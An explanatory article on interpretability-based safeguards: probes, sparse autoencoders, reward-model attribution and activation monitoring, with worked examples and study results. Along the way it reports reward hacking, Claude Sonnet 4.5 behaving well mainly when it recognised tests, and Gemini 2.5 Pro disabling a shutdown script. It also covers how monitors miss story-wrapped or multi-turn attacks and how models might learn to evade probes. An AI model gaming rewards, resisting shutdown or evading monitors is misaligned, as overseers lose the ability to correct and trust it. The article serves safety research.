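# Practical safeguards from interpretability: better reward models, safer prompts and monitoring of internal signals

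## Internal signals and the three places they can be used

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. A language model such as Claude or Gemini turns a prompt into text through a long calculation, and whoever runs the model can record every intermediate number. Researchers look in those numbers for patterns that match something a person would recognise, such as a false statement or a harmful request, and sometimes alter the numbers to see what changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says this work matters for safety because developers design the training procedure without choosing what the model learns, and because tests of outward behaviour can miss failures such as deception.

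A practical safeguard needs only a signal that tracks something of interest and a place to use it, not a full account of the model's calculation. The signal can be used in three places: the score that trains the model, the prompt the model runs on, and the time when it is producing an answer.

### Activations and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, transforms the result and adds it to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. Processing a 500-token prompt in a 40-layer model therefore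 produces 20,000 activations.

Single numbers in an activation are hard to interpret, because most of them respond to many unrelated things. Patterns across the whole list are more useful. Much of the field works on what researchers call the linear representation hypothesis, which holds, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, that concepts correspond to lines or flat subspaces among the activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of this kind that stands for one concept. The simplest way to find one is to subtract two averages:

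direction = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

Suppose a toy layer has activations of only two numbers. The mean activation is (4, 5) over a set of prompts that contain insults and (1, 1) over a similar set without them. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The projection of a new activation onto this direction measures how strongly the concept is present. It is calculated by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. For an activation of (2, 3), the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. The insulting prompts average 6.4 on this scale and the others 1.4, so 3.6 is slightly below the midpoint of 3.9. An activation of (6, 0) also projects to 3.6, although it is a very different pattern, because a projection keeps only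 an activation's position along one line.

The direction also depends on the two sets of prompts. If the insulting prompts happen to be shorter as well, the subtraction produces a mixture of insult and brevity, which can't be detected from the calculation alone.

Steering uses the same direction to change an activation instead of measuring it. While the model runs, a researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction. Subtracting twice the direction turns (2, 3) into (0.8, 1.4), and the projection drops from 3.6 to 1.6. The later layers then use the altered activation, and the researcher checks whether the answer changes.

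### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads an activation and scores whether a property is present. The score is

z = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number that sets the threshold. The dot is the multiply-and-add of the projection. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −3.9, the activation (2, 3) scores −0.3, or about 43%. In practice an algorithm fits w and b to labelled examples, so w need not match the difference in means: it settles on whatever separates the two sets best. A probe of this size costs almost nothing to run, since the model computes h anyway.

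For a direction or a probe, somebody has to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that requirement. It is a network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The d's are a fixed dictionary of directions, called features, and the f's give the strength of each feature in this activation. A penalty during training pushes most of the f's to zero. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) hypothesizes that a sparse enough code splits activations into single concepts a person can understand. Researchers then label each feature based on the texts on which it is most active.

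The rewriting loses some information. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with 16,384 features for one layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google. Its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the real activations, where 1 would mean that they pointed in exactly the same direction. The feature labels are also less reliable than they look. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), which reproduced the basic results of Anthropic's work on SAEs, found that steering with features was fragile because the effect depended on the layer, the strength and the context.

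### Reading a concept is not the same as finding it in use

Even if a probe detects false statements with 95% accuracy, the model may not use the same information when it answers. An activation contains plenty of information that the later layers don't use, and a probe will still detect it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reviews two earlier demonstrations. Ravichander and colleagues showed that probes recover concepts accurately even when those concepts are irrelevant to the model's task, and Elazar and colleagues found that removing a property from the activations often left the model's predictions unchanged. How strongly the information a probe finds affects the output also varies by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compared four models and found that relations between a concept and its parent category were linearly readable in all of them,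 but in Qwen3 14B the directions often only weakly influenced which words the model predicted.

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the SAE features that align with an existing truth probe are also the ones that affect the model's answer. They gave Gemma factual statements and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". They then ranked the features by w·d, which is how closely the probe's weights align with each feature, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to a small change in the feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

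Next they deleted features that ranked high on both lists, which flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and deleting random sets flipped about 1%. The probe's reading changed most when they deleted the probe-only features. The gap in flipped answers narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when the team chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half. These results also come from one probe on one model, so the exact ratio should not carry much weight. The deletions did not make the model honest. On a sample of 800 statements, they changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way.

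Whether a signal needs to influence the model's behaviour depends on how the signal is used. A monitor can flag harmful requests using a signal that reliably accompanies them, even if the model doesn't use that signal. Steering behaviour through the signal requires a causal link, because changing a signal the model doesn't use won't change its behaviour. Using the signal in training is harder, because a model rewarded for a low probe reading may learn to lower the reading without changing the behaviour.

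### From preferences to a reward, and from a reward to hacking

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then shape its behaviour with further training, and much of this relies on preferences. Raters, who may be people or other AI models, see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. From many such choices developers train a reward model, usually a language model in which a single number, the reward r, replaces the prediction of the next token. The link between scores and choices is

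P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or about 62%, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices the raters made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. With a gap of 0.5 in favour of A, the penalty is 0.47 if the rater chose A and 0.97 if the rater chose B. Adding ten to every score would not change any prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

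In the usual design, r is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last activation. A reward model therefore has the same form as a linear probe on a large network, and researchers can apply directions and SAE features to it as they would to any other language model.

The reward then trains the model that people will use. That model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drift, so that the quantity to maximise is

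reward − β × drift

where drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets the price of moving.

The weakness is that training raises r, which is only a proxy for quality. Suppose that raters who face two equally good answers pick the longer one 62% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices will add about 0.5 for the extra length. This accurately reflects the raters' preferences, but it also means that a model trained to raise r can gain half a point on any prompt by padding its answer, which is much easier than getting the answer right. Earning a high score without doing what the score's designers wanted it to measure is called reward hacking. The drift penalty limits how far the model can go to gain the half point, but r still rewards padding.

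Reward hacking can occur without a learned reward model. When automatic tests grade a model's code, the model can tailor its code to those tests. Tiwari and colleagues ran a side experiment on a probe for this behaviour, using a setting where the generated code passes the tests the model can see but fails the hidden ones. For example, a function that should add two numbers might return 5 because the visible test is 2 + 3.

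### Before release, before the answer, during the answer

Training is the earliest point at which an internal signal can help. Developers can use directions and features to find out what a reward model favors, then correct the score or the preference data behind it. They can also include a probe's reading in the reward. Both methods have wider effects than the other uses of internal signals because they change the model's weights, so a correction, good or bad, affects every later answer. Training is also when the model adapts to the signal.

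Once the weights are fixed, a developer can still change the prompt. Most products put written instructions before the user's message, and developers can read the activations that follow those instructions before the model starts its answer. They can compare readings under two wordings, or steer along a direction in the activations to test whether the concept it represents drives a behaviour. Mistakes are easy to undo because the next version of a prompt takes minutes to write.

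The last place to use internal signals is in monitoring the model while it answers. A probe can score each token's activation as the model computes it. The service can then stop the answer, or send it to a slower, more careful check, before the text reaches a user or an AI agent carries out an action. Monitoring doesn't change the model. It can fail by missing cases or raising false alarms, and the operator can adjust the threshold to get fewer of one but more of the other.

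### Usefulness ahead of full understanding

For several years many leading interpretability researchers regarded uses like these as by-products. Their goal was to reverse engineer a network by taking it apart into components and explaining how they combine to produce its behaviour. On 1 December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of course in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote that progress towards full understanding had been disappointing, and that most existing techniques struggled with large models, long written reasoning and models acting as agents. They now start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction, as Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

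Experience with SAEs was a major reason for the change. The Google DeepMind team spent most of 2024 on them, largely improving the trade-off between sparse codes and accurate reconstruction, but in hindsight could not tell how useful a better score was. They learned more from practical tasks. Contrary to their expectations, probes built on SAE features generally did no better on unfamiliar data. SAEs were good at finding things researchers had not thought to look for, such as an internal marker for whether the model knows facts about a person or place. Nanda (2025) said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave that week, that SAEs perform worse than steering vectors and linear probes when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

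The team's favourite example came from Anthropic, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before releasing it in 2025 and found a rate of 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to roughly 8%. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs had not beaten this method. Nanda and colleagues raise a possible confound, which is that the subtracted vector might contain something related to misalignment and so cause the behaviour it appeared to uncover, but they doubt that it did.

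Another of the team's cases needed no internal signal. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, suspected that it was confused about which instruction took precedence, and added to the prompt that shutdown had absolute priority. After that it always complied, though when another group, Palisade, tried the same fix, it did not fully work on some of OpenAI's Codex models. Any method that relies on activations has to do better than reading the model's reasoning and editing the prompt.

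Critics object to the choice for different reasons. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argued that nobody can trace the route from a fundamental discovery to its benefits in advance, and that Newton and Darwin would have failed a test that required it. He wrote that "everyone sure seems to have given up" in AI safety research more broadly, though he thought the DeepMind programme more principled than most. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from modest steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects to the incentives, arguing that interpretability projects require extra work but compete on a metric with methods that don't, so the projects that survive are those that won on the metric, regardless of what they explained. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) takes a position in between. It proposes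 training specialised AI assistants to understand models, and measuring success by predictions about a model's behaviour.

Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI, gives the fullest defence of the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that a developer who does not know why a fix works cannot know when it will stop working. He also points to progress. In 2022, an explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, while his team's later explanations of similar behaviours need about half a dozen much smaller parts. But those later explanations come from models the team built from scratch to be easy to interpret, and Gao concedes that every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. His case is a weak reason to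 wait for full understanding before using partial signals.

His warning about fixes that stop working is harder to dismiss. A comment under Gao's essay gives a specific version of it, which is that optimising for an interpretability signal creates pressure towards models that evade the signal. The pressure is strongest when the signal is part of the reward, and weaker when developers only use it to choose between versions of a model. A probe that plays no part in training avoids most of that pressure, though users can still search for wording that gets past it.

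## Building a probe and testing what it detects

Fitting a probe to stored activations is quick. Most of the work is deciding what the probe should detect, collecting examples, and checking what it learned. Probes often learn a different property from the intended one because it also happened to separate the examples.

### Defining the property and collecting examples

The definition has to specify what the property belongs to, because the labels depend on it. A situation can be high-stakes, a request or a reply can be harmful, and an answer is dishonest only in relation to what the model would otherwise have answered. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to detect harmful intent, so they labelled harmful requests as harmful whether or not the model complied. Tyagi and Heimersheim built probes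 for dishonesty in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under neutral prompts. Without that filter, the probes could have learned to detect mistakes instead.

The next step is to collect examples with the property and without it. Real examples are often scarce or private, so developers usually ask a language model to write them. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and found that its first examples relied on a few telltale words. They then had it invent situations first and write messages for each one, varying the tone, length, language and style. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10, and the team removed messages with middling ratings. They then fitted a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the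 words in a text but ignores their order, and removed the examples that were easiest for it to classify.

How many examples a probe needs depends mostly on how varied the property is. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes for three properties on Gemma-3-27B, using 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. When the generator was given the kinds of conversation to write, probes for high-stakes situations stopped improving after 110 to 170 examples. Probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed at least 350, and some were still improving at 590. About ten examples of any single kind gave a probe half of its eventual gain. But unjustified refusals and embellished summaries are both failures to follow an instruction, and a probe trained on one does not reliably detect the other.

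Developers can measure this transfer before they have real traffic by training a probe on one kind of synthetic example and testing it on the others. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Checkervarty's synthetic data, the typical transfer score was 0.98 for high stakes and 0.80 for instruction-following. The scores on real conversations were 0.87 and 0.59, so the synthetic test ranked the two properties correctly but overestimated how well the probe would detect them.

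A dataset for a rare behaviour may contain thousands of negative examples and only a handful of positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that using all the negatives works better than balancing the two sets. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of their five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 or more positives, there was almost no gain. Adding positives written by GPT-4o mini helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but adding enough to multiply the number of positives by 10 or 20 hurt performance, probably because the probes began to fit the generator's style. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and the results may not carry over to subtler misbehaviour.

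A probe's direction also depends on how its examples are worded. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied directions that are supposed to show whether a model recognises a test. Noël paired six ways of announcing a test with six ways of describing ordinary use, wrapped identical task text in each, and computed a difference-in-means direction for all 36 pairs. Directions from the same wording but different tasks were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but across wordings the similarity was only 0.37. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models separate tests from ordinary use better, and Noël could reproduce either answer by changing the wording. Three pairs that differed only in their description of ordinary use gave correlations between separation and model size of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. More tasks would not fix this, because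 the variation comes from the wording, so a developer who uses difference in means should average over many phrasings.

### Choosing a layer and combining token scores

The standard way to choose a layer is cross-validation. The developer splits the training data into, for example, five parts, fits a probe on four and scores it on the fifth, repeating until each part has been scored once. The developer then does the same for every other layer. McKenzie and colleagues did this for the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. Accuracy rose until layer 30 and then slowly declined, and they used layer 31 based on the results of an earlier run. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) instead used the layer halfway through the model.

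A probe produces one score per token, but a monitor usually needs one score per conversation. Averaging is the simplest way to combine them. Suppose a harmful request takes up ten tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a 20-token prompt but −0.94 in a 1,000-token prompt, where the probe misses the request.

Taking the maximum gives 5 in both cases, but the result then depends on a single token. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, a harmless 1,000-token prompt sets off a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a harmless million-token prompt almost always does.

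Attention pooling learns which tokens should count. It uses two lists of weights, v and q:

score = Σ aⱼ (v·hⱼ), where aⱼ = e^(q·hⱼ) / Σ e^(q·hₖ)

Here v scores each token as w did before, and q sets the token's share of the total. McKenzie and colleagues give one example where this works and one where it fails. In a message about money laundering, "launder" and "money" had high scores and large shares, so the probe flagged the message. In another message, "jammer" scored high, but "research" and "purposes" had the largest shares, and the probe classified the message as low-stakes.

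Attention pooling also works less well in long texts, because its weights must add up to one. A token with q·h = 5 gets 148 times the weight of a token at 0. It has 60% of the total weight among 100 tokens at 0, but 0.015% among a million. A compromise is to average the scores within a short sliding window and take the highest average. If ten harmful tokens in a row each score 5 and fill the window, the result is at least 5 at any prompt length, while a single stray token has less effect because it is averaged with its neighbors.

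The best way to combine information across tokens depends on the property being detected. For high stakes, McKenzie and colleagues got the best results with attention, a similar score-weighted average and the plain mean, which all performed similarly. Using only the last token consistently worked poorly. They suggest that judging the stakes requires the whole conversation. For harmful intent, Smith and colleagues found that taking the maximum across tokens worked best, and that using only the token marking the end of the user's message worked about as well.

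### Fitting, calibrating and setting a threshold

After choosing a layer and a pooling method, the developer fits the weights. A linear probe is a sensible start because it is less flexible than a larger network. Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even when the activations don't contain the property. A standard control is to shuffle the labels and fit the probe again. If the probe still scores well, its accuracy comes from its flexibility.

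A probe is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 70% of the conversations that score 70% have the property. The high-stakes probes were poorly calibrated and consistently scored too low compared with GPT-4o's labels. The usual correction is to fit a new scale and offset for z on examples the probe wasn't trained on. Those examples need a realistic mix of positives and negatives. If a probe was trained on equal numbers of each but only one conversation in a thousand is positive, a score of 90% corresponds to a probability of about 1%.

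Calibration doesn't change how the probe ranks conversations, so a developer who only needs a yes or no can skip it and choose a threshold. The threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 5 to missed attacks and 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, then chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error. With these weights, catching five more attacks in every hundred is worthwhile only if the false alarm rate rises by less than half a percentage point. They set the threshold on one dataset and reported results on another, because tuning it on the test data would make the probe look better than it is.

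### Testing on unfamiliar data: high-stakes conversations

The final test should use a different kind of data from the training data. Probes most often fail under distribution shift, when the data they are used on differs from the data they were built with. McKenzie and colleagues trained only on synthetic messages and tested on six outside datasets, including chatbot requests, medical notes, mental health posts and conversations with software tools. GPT-4o also labeled the test data. Human annotators agreed with its labels 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of the time.

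The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that the team had prompted or trained for the same task. The probes also needed about a million times less computation. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token, or 16 billion for an 8-billion-parameter monitor, while an attention probe on Llama's activations needs about 33,000. This comparison leaves out the computation that produces the activations, which is fair only if the service already runs the model that the probe reads.

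A probe can have a high AUROC and still perform weakly at the strict thresholds that many products need. When the team allowed only 1% of low-stakes conversations to trigger an alarm, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught 55%. The team recommends using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a check that uses more compute.

McKenzie and colleagues report in a summary of the work that adding 32 labelled examples from the target setting raised the probes' mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any language-model monitor's. But the team did not give the language models the same examples, so this part of the comparison favours the probes.

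Handwritten prompts exposed some of the probe's errors. It classified a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but changed its classification when the researchers deleted "emergency". The word filter had therefore reduced the probe's reliance on telltale words without removing it. Jokes lowered the score of serious content, as did burying a request for help with harassing people under a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

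### Long prompts and the redesigned Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because defenders ask about the same vulnerabilities as attackers do. They trained their probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short. The tests included prompts of up to about a million tokens, made by placing a request before, after or between whole code repositories.

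| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Maximum for each head, summed | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
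| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

A head is one set of pooling weights, and these probes used several at once. The pooling method explains the errors, since averaging and attention dilute a short request, while taking the maximum sets off false alarms. Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations do not fit in the accelerators' memory. The windowed probe performed nearly as well after training on short prompts only. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 probe designs and also found ones that take maximums.

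The figure for the linear probe probably exaggerates its weakness. On 12 public datasets, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, against 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression in earlier work, and they attribute the gap to training settings chosen for larger probes. The attention probe was among the best designs on the same datasets, where training and test data were alike, so its failure was due to length rather than training settings.

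The probe's design affected test error much more than its random starting point did. The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe that did best on validation data. This typically lowered the test error by 0.003, while changing from the linear probe to the best design lowered it by 0.039.

The windowed probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. The prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. Google used the findings when it added probes that detect cyberattacks to its public Gemini products.

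### Raw activations or SAE features

A probe can also read SAE features instead of raw activations. The developer picks the features whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples, then fits a classifier to them. Smith and colleagues expected this to help with unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental cues.

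They tested the idea on Gemma 2 9B with 4,046 training prompts. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. In others, an added instruction made the harmful text innocuous, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The unfamiliar test set used different sources, jailbreaks and instructions. A linear probe on raw activations scored an AUROC of 0.999 on this set. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the raw-activation probe on the unfamiliar set. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower there, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

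The comparison slightly favored the linear probe, because the team had used SAE features to find and remove accidental cues from the dataset, which helped both methods. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also detect such faults. When they tested SAE probes on many datasets under difficult conditions, the probes did not consistently beat the alternatives. The researchers recall in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong competing method.

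Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) provides the main counterexample, from a commercial product. It describes probes that find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese company. The team couldn't train on customers' messages for privacy reasons, so it trained on synthetic text and tested on real traffic. The probes read a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the one that answers the user. On real traffic, the SAE probes caught more personal data than any probe on raw activations, including attention probes, and Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

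Goodfire offers several possible reasons why its results differed from earlier work. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in other studies. Goodfire's SAE had fewer features relative to the model's size, and its probes labelled individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Much of the text was in Japanese, and the SAE probes had no advantage on English text alone. The team did not isolate the effect of any of these factors.

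Goodfire also reports an F1 score of 96% for its SAE probe, against 51% for the same Llama model when prompted to do the task. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, with recall, the share of true items that the detector flags. The probe had training examples and the prompted model did not, which weakens the gap as evidence that activations contain information that prompting can't elicit. An even smaller language model that the team fine-tuned on the task matched the SAE probe at finding exact matches and beat it on partial ones. The main argument for the probe is its low cost. It cost a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1 for comparable accuracy, and adding another probe to the same model costs almost nothing.

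Raw activations are therefore the better default, with SAE features worth trying when real examples are unavailable and the text is multilingual. An SAE may lack the concept a developer needs. In an artificial test with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, despite explaining about 71% of the variation in the activations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that linear probes can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when there are more concepts than numbers in the activation. For example, a probe trained on texts that combine concept 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 might fail on texts that combine 1 with 3.

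### One recipe on three benchmarks

A probe's score depends heavily on the data, even when the method stays the same. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) fed the last token's activation from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B to a six-layer network. The F1 score for detecting harm was 99.1% on the WildJailbreak benchmark, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0.

The gap more likely comes from what the labels cover than from the amount of data, because BeaverTails is the largest of the three datasets and had the lowest score. The researchers used only WildJailbreak's plainly worded requests and left out its jailbreaks. BeaverTails' labels mark whether a reply is harmful, which is harder to judge than whether somebody asked for something dangerous. The 99% score alone is a poor guide to how the recipe does elsewhere, and each probe had the advantage of being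 tested on the benchmark it was trained on.

Khatri and colleagues conclude that safety information in the activations is linearly separable. A six-layer network can't establish this because it can also learn nonlinear boundaries. A linear probe on the same activations would have tested the claim directly.

### Original activations or a second reading

Probes are appealing largely because activations from the original run are thought to contain information that the text does not. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how much worse a monitor performs without these activations in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They asked four open models whether the person who posted an online anecdote was in the wrong, and added a hint about the answer the user wanted. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the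 hint. It was a small set of trainable weights that switched on after the conversation ended and could use everything the model had computed until then.

The team trained one monitor on the original run and others on altered replays through the same model. They paraphrased the text in one replay, put the whole conversation word for word into a single message in another, and added a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) in a third. Every monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run.

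Monitors using activations from the original run had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for the two replays with unchanged wording and 0.87 to 0.91 for the paraphrased replays. The original run consistently beat the best replay, but never by more than 0.014. Its lead was often larger on anecdotes where paraphrasing changed what the model would have answered without the hint. Original activations seem to help most when behaviour depends on exact wording.

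The experiment covered only one-word answers to two-choice questions, with written reasoning switched off, so the advantage could be larger in long tasks. Every replay also went through the same model, so the result does not show how well a different model would do by reading the text. In the cases tested, the strongest argument for probing the original run is that it saves the compute needed for a second pass through the model.

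### Checks for false success

A probe can score well by detecting a cue that happens to accompany the property. Smith and colleagues found that a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced a sentiment probe back to the features behind it and found that the most informative one was about equally active on positive and negative texts and appeared to detect the subject area. Inspecting the highest-scoring features or texts is a quick way to find such cues.

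Researchers can also design the dataset to rule out a cue. Checkervarty's test sets for harmful replies mostly pair a harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt, so a probe that detects only the topic does no better than guessing. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) tested probes on a model that reads diagrams. The probes were meant to detect the colour of node A, but reached 100% accuracy on some parts of the image by detecting whatever colour was there. The researchers removed this shortcut by adding training diagrams that had no node A and were labelled "not applicable".

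Differences in format are easy to overlook. Noël examined a popular test set for evaluation awareness in which the positive examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the negatives are real user requests. Directions with no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. Any new probe should beat such a control, as well as simple classifiers based only on the text's words or length. Length can affect a probe even when the training set is balanced, because activations grow in magnitude as the context gets longer. Goodfire limits this effect by splitting messages into 128-token sections.

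Overlap between training and test data also inflates scores. Kramár and colleagues found that 1,711 of their 2,147 long attack prompts were built around requests that also appeared in the short training data, and excluded them from the evaluation, leaving 436. An exact-match search would have missed the overlap because the surrounding code made the prompts look different. A subtler problem arises when the same model labels both the training and the test data, as GPT-4o did for the high-stakes probes. Part of the measured accuracy may then reflect GPT-4o's own criteria for high stakes. Human labels on a sample of the test data limit this risk.

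A probe that passes all these checks can still become less accurate when the developer updates the model. Its weights fit one model's activations, and further training changes the activations that the same text produces. For example, the toy insult probe with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −3.9 gives an insulting prompt with the activation (4, 5) a score of 92%. If an update moves that activation to (3, 3.5), the score drops to 67%, and a threshold of 80% no longer catches the prompt. Nothing in the probe's output would reveal the change, so developers should keep a labelled test set and rerun it after every update. Refitting takes little work if they have also kept the training texts, since they only need to run these through the new model and fit the weights again.

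## Reading what a reward model rewards

The part of a reward model that works like a linear probe is its reward head, with weights w_r:

r = w_r·h + b_r

Here h is the final activation of the answer's last token, and b_r is a constant. Training a reward model fixes the direction, whereas finding a direction that represents the property is the hard part with most probes. The open question is which properties of an answer move h along the reward model's direction. Developers want to know this before they use the scores, because no other model has learned to exploit them yet.

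### Splitting one score into parts

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes an open-source library for taking these scores apart. Each layer has two components, attention (which brings in information from earlier tokens) and an MLP (a small network that transforms the result). Both add their output to the activation, so h is the sum of a starting list and everything the components added. The score splits in the same way:

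r = w_r·start + Σ (w_r·attention output + w_r·MLP output) + b_r

Suppose a toy model has one layer, activations of two numbers each, w_r = (0.5, 1) and b_r = −1. Two answers end in the same token, so their activations at that token start out equal.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Attention adds | (0, 2) | (0, 0.5) | 1.5 |
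| MLP adds | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | −0.5 |
| Final activation | (2, 2) | (1, 1.5) | 1 |

The preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. Component attribution is the list of gaps in the last column. Attention adds 1.5 to the preferred answer's lead, and the MLP subtracts 0.5. The library's Reward Lens applies w_r to the activation after every layer to give a running total. In a real model with dozens of layers, this shows how deep in the network the gap appears. Nadaf records the first layer at which the gap reaches half its final size.

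Both methods only read the activations. To test what a component causes, the library uses activation patching. It runs the model on the preferred answer, replaces one component's output with the output from the rejected answer, and lets the later components continue. In the toy model, swapping the attention output gives (1, 1.5). The MLP now receives the same input as it did for the rejected answer, so it adds nothing, and the score falls from 2 to 1. This effect of 1 differs from the 1.5 that attribution gave attention, because attribution doesn't account for how a change affects later components.

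### Attribution and swaps disagree

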